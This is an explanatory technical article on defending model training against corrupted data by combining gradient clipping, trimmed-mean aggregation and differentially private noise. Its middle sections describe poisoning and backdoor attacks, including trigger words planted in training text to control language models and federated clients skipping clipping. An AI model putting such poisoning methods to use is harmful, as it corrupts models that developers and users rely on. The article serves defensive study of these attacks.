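# Combining trimmed-mean gradient aggregation with differentially private noise against corrupted training data

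## Corrupted gradients, trimmed means and private noise

Trimmed-mean gradient aggregation keeps a few bad training examples from steering a machine-learning model. Differentially private noise is added during training so that an outsider who studies the trained model learns very little about whether any particular record was in the data. Both act when the algorithm combines many small suggested changes to the model into one.

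That algorithm is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for training neural networks. A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and a loss function measures how badly the model does on a given example. The gradient of that loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and moving the parameters a little way against it lowers the loss on that example. So a per-example gradient is, up to sign and scale, the change to the parameters that one training example asks for. At every step SGD draws a random batch of m examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters against the average:

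θ ← θ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_m) / m

Here θ stands for the parameters and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. SGD then draws another batch and repeats the update, often for tens of thousands of steps.

### One bad value in a mean

The problems that corruption causes already appear with a single parameter and a batch of five. The table compares the ordinary mean with a trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values and averages the other three.

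| Five gradient values | Mean | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1,000 | 200.76 | 1.0 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1,000,000 | 200,000.76 | 1.0 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1,000, 1,000 | 400.54 | 333.97 |

A single corrupted value can shift the mean by any amount. The trimmed mean stays at 1.0 with one corrupted value but fails with two, because it discards only one value at the top.

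In general, the trimmed mean of m numbers drops the f largest and the f smallest and averages the remaining m − 2f. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) uses the fraction β = f/m instead, so that (1 − 2β)m values remain. Corrupted values can still shift the trimmed mean. If the corrupted value in the second row were 0 instead of 1,000, trimming would remove 0 and 1.1 and the mean would be 0.9. But as long as no more than f values are corrupt, every value that survives trimming is either honest or lies between two honest ones, which limits how far the corrupt values can shift the mean.

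Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, which *Robust Training in High Dimensions via Block Coordinate Geometric Median Descent* (Acharya, Hashemi and colleagues) defines as the smallest fraction of contamination that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. A single corrupt value can do this to a mean, however many values it averages, so the mean's breakdown point is 0 in the limit. SGD has the same breakdown point because it averages gradients. A trimmed mean has a breakdown point of about β. The median, which is what remains after trimming all but the middle, has a breakdown point of one half. No sensible estimator can exceed that, because beyond one half most of the values are corrupt.

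*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that one participant can set an average to any value it wants. To make the average of n vectors equal U, the attacker sends n·U minus the sum of the other vectors. For example, if the four honest values are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, an attacker who wants an average of −3 sends −18.8. The same method works against any weighted sum that gives the attacker some weight, so changing the weights does not help unless somebody knows whose weight to set to zero.

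A real gradient has millions of entries instead of one, so "largest" has to be defined. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) trims each coordinate separately, while other methods discard whole gradients based on their length.

### Wrong labels, damaged inputs, altered gradients

The simplest corruption is a wrong label, such as "dog" on a photograph of a cat. The input can also be damaged while the label is correct. Acharya and colleagues simulated this by adding strong noise to images, by blurring them, and by setting 90% of the pixels to 0 or 1. Even when the example is intact, its gradient can be corrupted after it is computed. In *Rényi Differential Privacy of Propose-Test-Release*, Wang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2022) attribute this to failing hardware or unreliable links between machines.

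The distinction matters for trimming because a mislabelled example still passes through the model's own loss function. Its gradient is computed correctly from wrong data, and may be no longer than the gradients around it. A gradient altered in transit need not correspond to any example, and can have any length and direction. A method that copes with F arbitrary gradients per batch therefore also copes with F wrong labels or F damaged inputs, so Wang and colleagues model all corruption as arbitrary gradients. The drawback is that the method must prepare for faults much worse than most of those that occur.

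Some training data is corrupted deliberately, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how. Outsiders can leave bad data on the web for scrapers to collect, or submit it directly to a spam filter or a database of user profiles. In federated learning, where many devices train on their own data and send only updates to a central server, an attacker controls the inputs, labels and updates of its own device. The attack in the paper's spam example requires little access. An attacker fills spam messages with words from legitimate mail, and if those messages enter the training set labelled "spam", the filter starts giving legitimate mail higher spam scores.

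A "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything at all. The word comes from the Byzantine generals problem, an allegory in distributed computing about commanders who must agree on a plan while some of them are unreliable. In the set-up that Blanchard and colleagues use, a central server sends the current parameters to n workers, each worker returns a gradient estimate, and up to f of the workers are Byzantine. The Byzantine workers know the server's aggregation rule, see the honest workers' vectors and can act together. The server is assumed to be reliable. Byzantine workers need not be malicious, and Blanchard and colleagues mention stalled processes and uneven shares of data as everyday causes. The term describes the worst case that a method must survive, and whether the method can survive it depends on the corruption ratio, which is the share of participants or examples that are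 wrong.

### Differential privacy and sensitivity

Robust averaging does not protect confidentiality. The standard tool for that is differential privacy. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as relatively mature and in use at large technology companies and the US Census Bureau, but says it has few standards. To address that shortage, NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025).

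Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, start from a table of hospital admissions. An analyst asks for the average bill. Differential privacy requires that the answer come out nearly the same, in distribution, whether or not any one patient's row is in the table. Formally, a randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs,

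Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, interprets the privacy guarantee from the patient's side. Leaving δ aside, joining the dataset multiplies the chance of an output that would hurt her by at most e^ε, which is 1.11 for ε = 0.1 and 2.72 for ε = 1. Ponomareva and colleagues report that deep learning practitioners usually relax ε to anything up to 10, where the limit is about 22,000 and the guarantee, taken at face value, is rather weak.

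The parameter δ is an allowance for failure. In the worst case that Ponomareva and colleagues consider, each of the n records is fully exposed with probability δ, so the expected number of exposed records is δ·n, which is ten for a million records and δ = 10⁻⁵. They note that Gaussian noise does not fail in this all-or-nothing way, but the usual advice is still to keep δ well below 1/n.

"Differ in one record" is also ambiguous. It usually means adding or removing a record, but some authors mean replacing one record with another, which gives a guarantee roughly twice as strong for the same ε. Values of ε are comparable only if they use the same convention.

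The amount of noise an answer needs depends on how far one record can move it. The global sensitivity of a function f is the largest distance between f(D) and f(D′) over all pairs of neighbouring datasets, however unrealistic. The local sensitivity fixes D as the actual dataset and varies only its neighbour. Suppose f is the median of five values between 0 and 100, and one record can be replaced. For 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, the median can move by at most 0.1, so the local sensitivity is 0.1. But for 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, changing one 0 to 100 moves the median from 0 to 100, so the global sensitivity is 100. Scaling the noise to the local sensitivity would add much less noise in the first case, but doing so directly is unsafe because the amount of noise would depend on the private values and could leak information about them.

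The Gaussian mechanism plays safe. It releases f(D) plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ times the global sensitivity, where σ is the noise multiplier. For ε below 1, a multiplier of

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

is enough. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ this comes to about 9.7, so the noise is nearly ten times as large as the biggest effect any one record can have. (Wang and colleagues print the relation with σ multiplying the square root instead of dividing it, which would make more noise mean less privacy; the Rényi formula beside it is correct.)

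### One step of DP-SGD

A neural network's gradient has no known upper limit on its length, so the sum of a batch's gradients has no usable global sensitivity. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) imposes a limit. Nearly all later work modifies the paper's method, DP-SGD. For a dataset of N examples, a step goes as follows.

1. **Sample.** Each example enters the batch independently with probability q, so that the batch holds about m = qN examples.
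2. **Clip.** Compute every per-example gradient g and replace it with g / max(1, ‖g‖/R), where ‖g‖ is its length and R is the clipping bound. With R = 1 the gradient (3, 4), of length 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
3. **Sum.** Add up the clipped gradients. Adding or removing one example now changes the sum by at most R.
4. **Add noise.** To each coordinate of the sum, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σR.
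5. **Update.** Divide by m and take an ordinary SGD step.

Clipping has to come before summing. Many engineers clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy and can do so after averaging, but that would not limit what a single example contributes. Abadi and colleagues add noise at every step rather than only to the final parameters, because nobody has a tight bound on how far one record can move those parameters, and noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model. Anything the algorithm computes from the noisy sum, including intermediate models, is covered by the same privacy guarantee.

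Noise that is small on each coordinate can still be much larger overall than the gradient it is added to. With N = 60,000, q = 0.01, R = 1 and σ = 4, the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.0067 after division by m = 600. In a model with a million parameters, however, the full noise vector has a length of about 6.7, while the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most about 1. Training can still make progress because the noise is fresh at every step and partly cancels over many steps, while the useful part of the gradient does not, but accuracy still falls. Ponomareva and colleagues reported that, as of 2023, the best private model trained without extra data on the ImageNet image benchmark got 32.4% right at ε = 8, compared with 76.8% for the same architecture without privacy.

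### How the loss adds up

Each step uses the data again and loses some privacy. The simplest rule bounds the total loss by adding the ε's and the δ's of all steps, but this bound is very loose. If every step uses the whole dataset with σ = 10, each step is (0.57, 10⁻⁷)-private by the Gaussian formula, and a hundred steps add up to ε = 57 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

Mironov's Rényi differential privacy keeps better books. It measures the gap between the two output distributions with the Rényi divergence, which comes in a version for every order α > 1:

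D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_{x∼Q}[(P(x)/Q(x))^α]

One use of the Gaussian mechanism has a Rényi privacy loss of exactly α/(2σ²) at order α, and the losses of successive steps add at each order. So n steps with multiplier σ have the same loss as one step with multiplier σ/√n. A total loss of c at order α converts back to ε = c + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), and one picks the α that minimizes ε. In the example, a hundred steps at σ = 10 are equivalent to one step at σ = 1. The best order is close to 5.8, where this accounting gives ε ≈ 5.3 instead of 57 for the same noise. These rules are now well enough established that *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026) encodes the definition of Rényi differential privacy, the composition theorem and the Gaussian mechanism in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

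Sampling batches at random reduces the privacy loss further. If each example has only a small probability q of being in the batch, an observer of that step cannot be sure the example was used, and for small ε the step's privacy loss shrinks to roughly q times its value without sampling. Abadi and colleagues combined random sampling with the moments accountant, a method they developed for tracking privacy loss that is closely related to Rényi accounting. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, they obtained ε = 1.26 after 10,000 steps, compared with 9.34 under the best earlier composition theorem. Later accountants give slightly tighter bounds. For a million examples, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and 100 passes over the data, Ponomareva and colleagues report ε = 4.95 with Rényi accounting and 4.62 with a newer method that tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss.

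The saving requires batches drawn at random and independently, but most training code shuffles the data once per pass and cuts it into consecutive batches. Abadi and colleagues also shuffled, for efficiency, though their analysis assumed independent batches. Shuffling gives some benefit, but the best proven bounds for it are weaker. Ponomareva and colleagues say it is common, though inaccurate, to train with shuffled batches and report the stronger figure for independent ones.

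### Records, users and clients

These guarantees protect a single record, but one person may have several. A patient with twenty admissions, for example, has twenty rows. A guarantee of (ε, δ) for one row becomes (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) for k rows together. Ponomareva and colleagues work through the case of k = 20, where a respectable ε = 2 for each example becomes ε = 40 for each user, which is too large to give meaningful protection. To keep the user's δ at 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, they had to start from a δ of 10⁻²⁴ for each example.

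The remedy is to make the user the unit of privacy protection from the start. In federated training, the server can clip the whole update from a user's device and add noise proportional to the clipping bound, so the guarantee covers everything the user contributed. The choice of unit has to be reconsidered when the participants are institutions. Protecting a hospital as one client hides whether that hospital took part, which is more than a patient needs and requires far more noise with ten hospitals than with a million phones. Record-level protection hides a single row inside a hospital but leaves the hospital's overall pattern visible.

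### Wanting both at once

Suppose several hospitals want to train one model to read chest scans. The scans are confidential and unreliable: some carry the wrong diagnosis code, one scanner may have been out of calibration for a month, and a bug in one site's export software may scramble the data it sends. A bank training a fraud detector has similar problems, and fraudsters also write some of its records.

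As Abadi and colleagues note, DP-SGD protects honest records even when an adversary controls some or all of the other training data. But this guarantee only limits leakage, and a perfectly private model can still be wrong. Trimming limits the effect of corrupt records but does not by itself guarantee privacy. Without noise, a trimmed mean is an exact function of the values that remain, so withdrawing one honest patient shifts it by a definite amount that an observer might detect.

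The two protections can also interfere with each other. Trimming requires comparing gradients, which some privacy techniques are designed to prevent. Goldblum and colleagues point to secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that masks each client's update before it reaches the server, so the server cannot screen updates for corruption. If the server is allowed to see raw gradients, it can compare them, but which ones it drops then depends on private data. The noise therefore has to cover the effect of one record on the trimmed result, not only on a plain sum.

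## Checking what clipping and noise already do against poisoned data

Clipping in DP-SGD keeps a corrupted value of 1,000,000 from entering the sum at full size, and the noise might mask what the corrupted gradient still contributes. An engineer should therefore check how much protection DP-SGD already gives before adding a trimming step. That protection depends mostly on how many records are corrupt.

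### A limit on each gradient

Suppose F of the m gradients in a batch are corrupt, and compare the batch's mean with the mean it would have had with honest gradients in those F places. Swapping an honest clipped gradient for a corrupt one changes the sum by at most 2R, which happens when the two point in opposite directions at full length. F swaps change the sum by at most 2FR, so

shift of the mean ≤ 2FR/m

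With m = 256, F = 26 (about 10% of the batch) and R = 1, the limit is 52/256, or 0.20.

Whether a shift of 0.20 is small depends on the length of the honest gradients' mean. This is usually much less than R, because honest gradients point in different directions and partly cancel. If the mean has a length of 0.15, a shift of 0.20 can reverse the step. Lowering R stops helping once R is below the length of nearly every gradient. Nearly all clipped gradients then have the same length, so the corrupt ones have no advantage in size, but they still make up 26/256 of the total whatever R is.

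With σ = 1.1, the noise on each coordinate of the mean has a standard deviation of 1.1/256, or about 0.0043. For a model with 10,000 parameters, the whole noise vector is √10,000 = 100 times as long, or about 0.43, which is twice the largest shift that the corrupt gradients can cause.

This advantage disappears within a few steps. Because the noise is fresh at every step, its total length after T steps is only about 0.43·√T. A poison that always pushes the same way accumulates to 0.20·T, so it overtakes the noise by the fifth step, once T exceeds (0.43/0.20)². In a milder case, the honest gradients that the corrupt ones replace would have cancelled out. The shift is then FR/m = 0.10 per step, and overtaking the noise takes about 18 steps, still a tiny part of a training run. Along the poison's direction, the noise hides little of the poison even on the first step, when its standard deviation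 there is 0.0043.

These figures describe what the poison can do if nothing counteracts it. In real training, the honest gradients usually grow as the model drifts away from the honest data, and they pull it back, although clipping limits them to R as well.

### From one record to many

Differential privacy gives a second, more general limit. Let D₀ be the clean dataset and D_k the dataset after an attacker has changed k records. Make the changes one at a time, so that D₁, D₂ and so on lie in between. Each dataset in this chain differs from the next in one record, so the definition of differential privacy applies to each pair. Leaving δ aside,

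Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D_(k−1)) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S]

This is group privacy, the same rule that multiplies ε by k for a patient with k admissions. If S is the set of models that do what the attacker wants, k poisoned records can multiply the attacker's chance of success by at most e^(kε).

That factor grows exponentially with the number of corrupted records. At ε = 2, three records can multiply an outcome's probability by e⁶, or about 400, which could raise it from 0.1% on clean data to 40%. With a fourth record, the factor is nearly 3,000 and the bound exceeds 1, so it rules out nothing. By comparison, corrupting 10% of a 60,000-record dataset involves 6,000 records. If ε was computed for adding or removing a record, altering one counts as two changes, so the guarantee covers only half as many altered records.

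Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, restated this bound from the attacker's side. Their attacker tries to minimize an objective, such as the squared distance between the trained model and the model the attacker wants. If the objective is never negative, poisoning k records can reduce its expected value to no less than e^(−kε) times the original. To reduce the expected value by a factor of 1,000, an attacker needs at least ln(1,000)/ε records, which rounds up to 70 at ε = 0.1 and four at ε = 2.

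Ma and colleagues then tried to reach this limit. Their attacks picked influential records and adjusted them by gradient descent. They attacked two older kinds of private learner, one that adds a random term to the loss and one that adds noise to the finished model. On records of 310 orthopaedic patients, with ε = 0.1, the attacks pushed the learner towards classifying a cluster of ten abnormal patients as normal. On a wine dataset, with ε = 1, poisoning 100 of 1,598 records made a private regression overrate one of the worst wines. The attacks grew stronger with more poisoned records and with a larger ε. They still fell well short of the theoretical limit, either because better attacks exist or because the bound ignores how the learner works. Real protection may be stronger than the formula suggests.

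*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a tighter calculation for DP-SGD, using the fact that a random batch usually contains few of the k poisoned records. The method weights each possible number of poisoned records in the batch by its probability, assumes each record moves the sum by at most R, and combines the training steps numerically. When σ is large compared with the sampling probability q, a training step behaves almost like the plain Gaussian mechanism with a multiplier of σ/q.

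Abadi and colleagues reported ε = 1.26 for q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps. Under this approximation, poisoning k records at those settings has the same effect as shifting a normal distribution by k/4 standard deviations. With three poisoned records, an outcome with a probability of 0.1% on clean data can rise to about 1%, whereas the simple rule would allow 4.4%. With 20 records it can rise to 97%, so even the better accounting guarantees almost no protection once 0.03% of a dataset of 60,000 is poisoned.

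The guarantee concerns the probability that private training produces a given prediction, so certifying that prediction also requires training many models and counting how often it appears.

### Early experiments: label flips and hidden triggers

The formal guarantee covers so few records that only experiments can show whether there is any protection at higher corruption ratios. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested DP-SGD and a close variant as a general defence, mostly with too little noise for meaningful privacy. They had noticed that poisoned gradients tend to be larger in magnitude than clean ones and to point in different directions.

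Their first test used a linear classifier to tell pictures of dresses from coats. They added randomly mislabelled examples, up to 40% of the number of clean ones. At 40%, accuracy fell by only 2.8% of its original value under ordinary training, and by 1.1% with clipping at R = 4. Adding noise on top of the clipping made the result worse.

A stronger attack defeated the defence. It again added 40% poisons, but 3,970 of the 4,320 poisons were copies of one coat picture. Accuracy fell by 17.8% without clipping and by 21.7% with clipping at R = 2. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic, and a check for duplicates would catch it. It is still instructive because identical examples have identical gradients, which add up without cancelling.

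The same pattern appeared in targeted attacks, which aim to make the model misclassify one chosen example. Hong and colleagues ran these on a model that sorts shoppers by their purchases. An attacker limited to one poison succeeded in 47% of cases, and clipping at R = 0.1 cut this to 9%. When the attacker could use several poisons, the success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping bound the researchers tried, although clipping raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.08 to 5.43. Adding noise with a multiplier of 0.4 brought the success rate down to 7%, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy.

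Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, got better results against backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns from poisoned examples. The model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. The trigger in this study was the phrase "differential privacy", placed at the start of fewer than 0.5% of the training texts, which were also given a wrong label. In a small convolutional network that sorted encyclopaedia entries by topic, the backdoor worked about 95% of the time. Clipping at R = 10⁻⁵ reduced this to 0.2%, and accuracy stayed at about 98.5%.

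The result was sensitive to the choice of R, however. The paper's full table shows the same backdoor still working 98.8% of the time at R = 10⁻⁴, although the main text reports a fall to 0.8% at that setting. When Xu and colleagues used triggers designed with access to a trained model, R = 10⁻⁵ was no longer strict enough, and the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time. On a dataset of short questions, the BERT language model kept its backdoor until clipping had reduced its accuracy from 96% to 62%. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the attack's success, so cannot tell whether a given R is strict enough.

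Noise helped more here than in the label-flipping test. For BERT on film reviews, the backdoor worked 50% of the time with clipping alone, 91% with noise alone and 34% with both, at nearly the same accuracy.

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) designed poisons that do not rely on long gradients. They made barely visible changes to correctly labelled images so that the combined gradient of the poisoned images pointed in the same direction as the gradient that would teach the model to misclassify one particular picture. Clipping does not change that direction. The attack worked in about 90% of trials against undefended models when 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images were poisoned.

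To push the attack's success rate below 15%, Geiping and colleagues had to add so much noise that accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. They also found that an attacker who knew the noise level could counter this defence well with a simple method, applying the same clipping and fresh random noise to the poison gradients while designing the images. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient, but Geiping and colleagues clipped the gradient of the whole batch to save computation, so their experiment is better evidence about noise than about per-example clipping.

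Trimming may not stop this attack either. In a separate test, a filter that looked for outliers in the model's internal features removed 248 poisoned images, compared with the 200 that random selection would have removed.

### A language model with more and more poison

The earlier studies used models that are small by current standards. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) included a much larger one in *AMULET*, a software library for testing how a defence against one risk affects others. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, to classify 67,349 film-review sentences as positive or negative. The trigger was the meaningless word "cf", inserted at a random position. The table gives averages over five training runs for each configuration.

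| Poisoned records | Backdoor success without DP-SGD | With DP-SGD, ε = 8 | With DP-SGD, ε = 1 | Accuracy at ε = 8 | Accuracy at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (0.01%) | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 (0.1%) | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 (1%) | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 (5%) | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

At ε = 8, private training almost eliminated a backdoor planted with 67 poisoned records, but it gave practically no protection against 3,367. Its accuracy was less than two points below the 95.8% reached by training on clean data without privacy.

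Waheed and colleagues offer two explanations for this pattern. The one that fits better is that a few dozen poisoned records are isolated outliers that clipping and noise can suppress, whereas thousands of them form a group whose gradients all point the same way and add up, as in the calculation for a batch of 256. They also link the pattern to the bound of Ma, Zhu and Hsu, which does predict that protection fades as poisons multiply. But the bound cannot explain why 67 poisons failed, because a factor of e⁶⁷ is too large to rule out any outcome.

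With 673 poisons, tightening the privacy setting from ε = 8 to ε = 1 lowered the backdoor's success by only about 4.5 points, and accuracy fell by the same amount. Clipping may therefore account for most of the protection, although the experiment had no run with clipping alone. Waheed and colleagues also cite conflicting studies of simpler models. One attributes the benefit to clipping alone, and another found that private models can be more vulnerable than ordinary ones because privacy and poisoning reduce accuracy on the same records.

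The comparison defense was ONION, a filter that deletes words a language model scores as unlikely in context. It held the backdoor's success rate to between 7% and 8% at every poison count, whether 6 records or 3,367, and lowered accuracy by about two points. It worked only because the trigger was an odd word that a filter could find.

A team deciding whether to trim can run the same kind of sweep on its own data. It adds known corruption at several ratios, up to the highest it expects, and trains with DP-SGD at the intended ε for each one. Testing only a single low ratio would make clipping and noise look far more effective than they are. If the damage is too large, the team repeats the sweep with trimming to see whether it helps. It may not, because plain means can beat robust rules when the corruption consists of wrong labels.

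Such a test also assumes that every poisoned record passes through the clipping step. In federated learning, clients may run DP-SGD on their own devices, so malicious clients can skip it. In *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026), those that did planted backdoors with close to 100% success when there was no other defence, a much higher rate than those that applied it.

### Letting the clipping bound follow the data

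All these experiments used a fixed bound R, which becomes too loose as training goes on because honest gradients shrink while a corrupt one can stay at length R. *Label Robust and Differentially Private Linear Regression* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) showed that a bound that adapts to the data can provably withstand a substantial share of wrong labels without any trimming.

In linear regression the model predicts a number y from an input vector x. The gradient for one example is the input multiplied by the residual, which is the prediction minus the label:

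g = x · (prediction − y)

An attacker can exploit ordinary clipping because it limits only the length of the product of the residual and the input. Suppose R = 1 and an input has a length of 0.01. The attacker can change its label until the residual is 100, and clipping does not shrink the gradient because its length is still only 1. Existing methods for adapting R have the same weakness because they also use only the product.

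Liu and colleagues clip the gradient's two factors separately, the input to length A and the residual to size B. If B is 3, the residual of 100 in the example becomes 3 and the gradient shrinks to 0.03. No clipped gradient can be longer than A·B, so the algorithm scales its noise to that product.

The algorithm splits the data into three equal parts. It uses the first part once, to privately estimate the typical length of an input, and sets A high enough that it should clip no honest input. At every step, it uses the second part to estimate the current size of honest residuals, with a private method that stays accurate when a minority of labels are wrong, and sets B to clip only a small share of those residuals. It then computes the gradients of all examples in the third part, clips them, averages them and adds noise. As the model improves, honest residuals shrink and B shrinks with them,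 which reduces both the influence of each wrong label and the amount of noise.

The guarantee says how many examples this takes. Let d be the number of parameters and ρ the error to be reached, as a multiple of the natural scatter in the labels. Let κ be the condition number, the ratio between the largest and the smallest variance of the inputs in any direction. Apart from constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs

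n ≈ d/ρ² + √κ · d/(ερ)

examples, provided that the share of wrong labels is no larger than ρ. The first term would be there without privacy, and the second is the price of privacy. For d = 100, ρ = 0.1, ε = 1 and κ = 1, the terms are 10,000 and 1,000. With κ = 100, both are 10,000. Liu and colleagues also prove that no method can push the error much below the share of wrong labels, even with unlimited data and no privacy. Earlier algorithms with both guarantees needed somewhat fewer examples but took exponential time.

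The result depends on the inputs being uncorrupted. Uncorrupted inputs point in many directions, so even if an attacker controls the labels of 10% of them, their gradients partly cancel. An attacker who can also choose the inputs can align them, and the clipped average may then be far off. The proof also covers only linear regression on data without heavy tails, and it requires knowing an upper limit on the share of wrong labels in advance. Liu and colleagues write that to handle corrupted inputs, the algorithm would also have to estimate the mean of the gradients robustly and privately, and that they know of no linear-time method for doing this.

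## Choosing how to trim gradients

Unlike clipping, which shortens corrupted gradients but leaves them in the average, trimming removes some gradients altogether. Papers use "trimmed mean" for two procedures, one that ranks whole gradients by length and one that ranks the values in each coordinate separately. The two can give quite different results on the same batch.

### Two rules with one name

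Norm-based trimming comes from Gupta, Liu and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Machine Learning*. Let g₍₁₎, g₍₂₎, …, g₍m₎ be the gradients of a batch in order of length, shortest first. The rule drops the F longest and adds up the others:

trimmed sum = g₍₁₎ + g₍₂₎ + … + g₍m−F₎

Wang and colleagues use this sum in their private algorithm. Dividing the sum by m − F gives a mean and only rescales the learning rate.

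*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* analyses the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which drops the f largest and f smallest of each parameter's m values and averages the rest. Because it trims each parameter separately rather than comparing whole gradients, the dropped values can come from different gradients for different parameters.

Take a model with two parameters and a batch of eight gradients, two of them corrupt.

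| Gradient | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.2) | 1.02 | honest |
| (0.9, −0.1) | 0.91 | honest |
| (1.1, 0) | 1.10 | honest |
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.81 | honest |
| (1.2, −0.2) | 1.22 | honest |
| (1.0, 0) | 1.00 | honest |
| (−10, 0) | 10.00 | corrupt |
| (−0.9, 0) | 0.90 | corrupt |

The honest gradients have a mean of (1.0, 0). The mean of all eight is −0.61 in the first coordinate, so an ordinary SGD step would go the wrong way. (The second coordinate stays close to 0 throughout, so the figures below are for the first.)

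Norm-based trimming with F = 2 drops (−10, 0) and the honest gradient (1.2, −0.2). The other six average 0.65. The corrupted gradient (−0.9, 0) stays because it is the second shortest of the eight. A gradient's length does not depend on its direction, so reversing an honest gradient does not change its place in the ranking.

Coordinate-wise trimming with f = 2 drops −10 and −0.9 at the bottom and 1.1 and 1.2 at the top. The remaining values, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, average 0.925. This is much closer to 1.0 but still too low, because trimming removes two honest values at the top to match the two corrupt ones at the bottom.

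*Phocas* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) corrects for this with a second pass that averages the m − f values nearest to the trimmed mean. In the example, those are the six honest values, and their average is exactly 1.0. The correction made a difference in one test, where 6 of 20 workers sent the negative sum of all correct gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰. Training with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean ended at a bad solution, while Phocas performed as if there were no attack.

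### What each rule can withstand

If the batch contains at most F corrupted gradients, norm-based trimming ensures that no surviving corrupted gradient is longer than the longest honest one. This is because whenever a corrupted gradient survives, the rule must have dropped an honest gradient that is at least as long.

Gupta and colleagues prove convergence for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum. Let λ be a lower limit on the bowl's curvature and μ an upper limit. Leaving sampling noise aside, at distance r from the minimum each honest gradient moves the model towards it with a strength of at least λr, and no honest gradient is longer than μr. At least m − 2F honest gradients remain, against at most F corrupted ones. The honest ones therefore prevail if (m − 2F)·λ > F·μ, which is the same as

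F/m < λ/(2λ + μ)

This limit is at most one third, when λ = μ, and falls to about 8% when μ is ten times λ. Even below the limit, the theorem guarantees only that the model ends up near the minimum, and smaller steps do not remove the remaining error.

Gupta and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 40 workers, 8 of which reversed their gradients without changing the length. Norm-based trimming did about as well as coordinate-wise trimming. But the test was lenient, because 8 reversed gradients roughly cancel 8 of the 32 honest ones. Even a plain mean would have pointed in the right direction, with about 60% of the proper length.

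Wang and colleagues tested reversed gradients in private training on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, at ε = 2. With noise set by the global sensitivity, reversing 20% of the gradients lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 65.1%. Adding large random noise to 20% of them, which makes them very long, lowered it only to 70.8%. In a version that adds less noise and adjusts F during training, reversing gradients lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

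Coordinate-wise trimming can also handle faults that affect different workers in different coordinates, such as bits flipped on a bad connection. Every gradient in the batch may then contain a wrong entry, so dropping whole gradients does not help. Xie and colleagues prove that the coordinate-wise rule still has a bounded error if fewer than half of the values in each coordinate are wrong and f is large enough to cover them. When they flipped bits in one of the 20 values in each of the first 1,000 coordinates, only the coordinate-wise trimmed mean and Phocas tolerated the errors.

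Norm-based trimming takes less computation than coordinate-wise trimming. For m gradients with d parameters each, it computes m lengths and sorts them once, which takes time proportional to m·(d + log m). Coordinate-wise trimming ranks m values for each parameter, which takes about d·m·log m with ordinary sorting. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, with 431,080 parameters, a training step took 0.57 seconds with norm-based trimming and 0.90 seconds with coordinate-wise trimming. Robust averages that compare distances between gradients took more than 2 seconds.

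### Measuring robustness with one number

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, defined a measure that allows direct comparison of averaging rules. Suppose up to f of n vectors are corrupt. A rule A is (f, κ)-robust if, for all vectors x₁, …, x_n and every set S containing n − f of them,

‖A(x₁, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖x_i − x̄_S‖²

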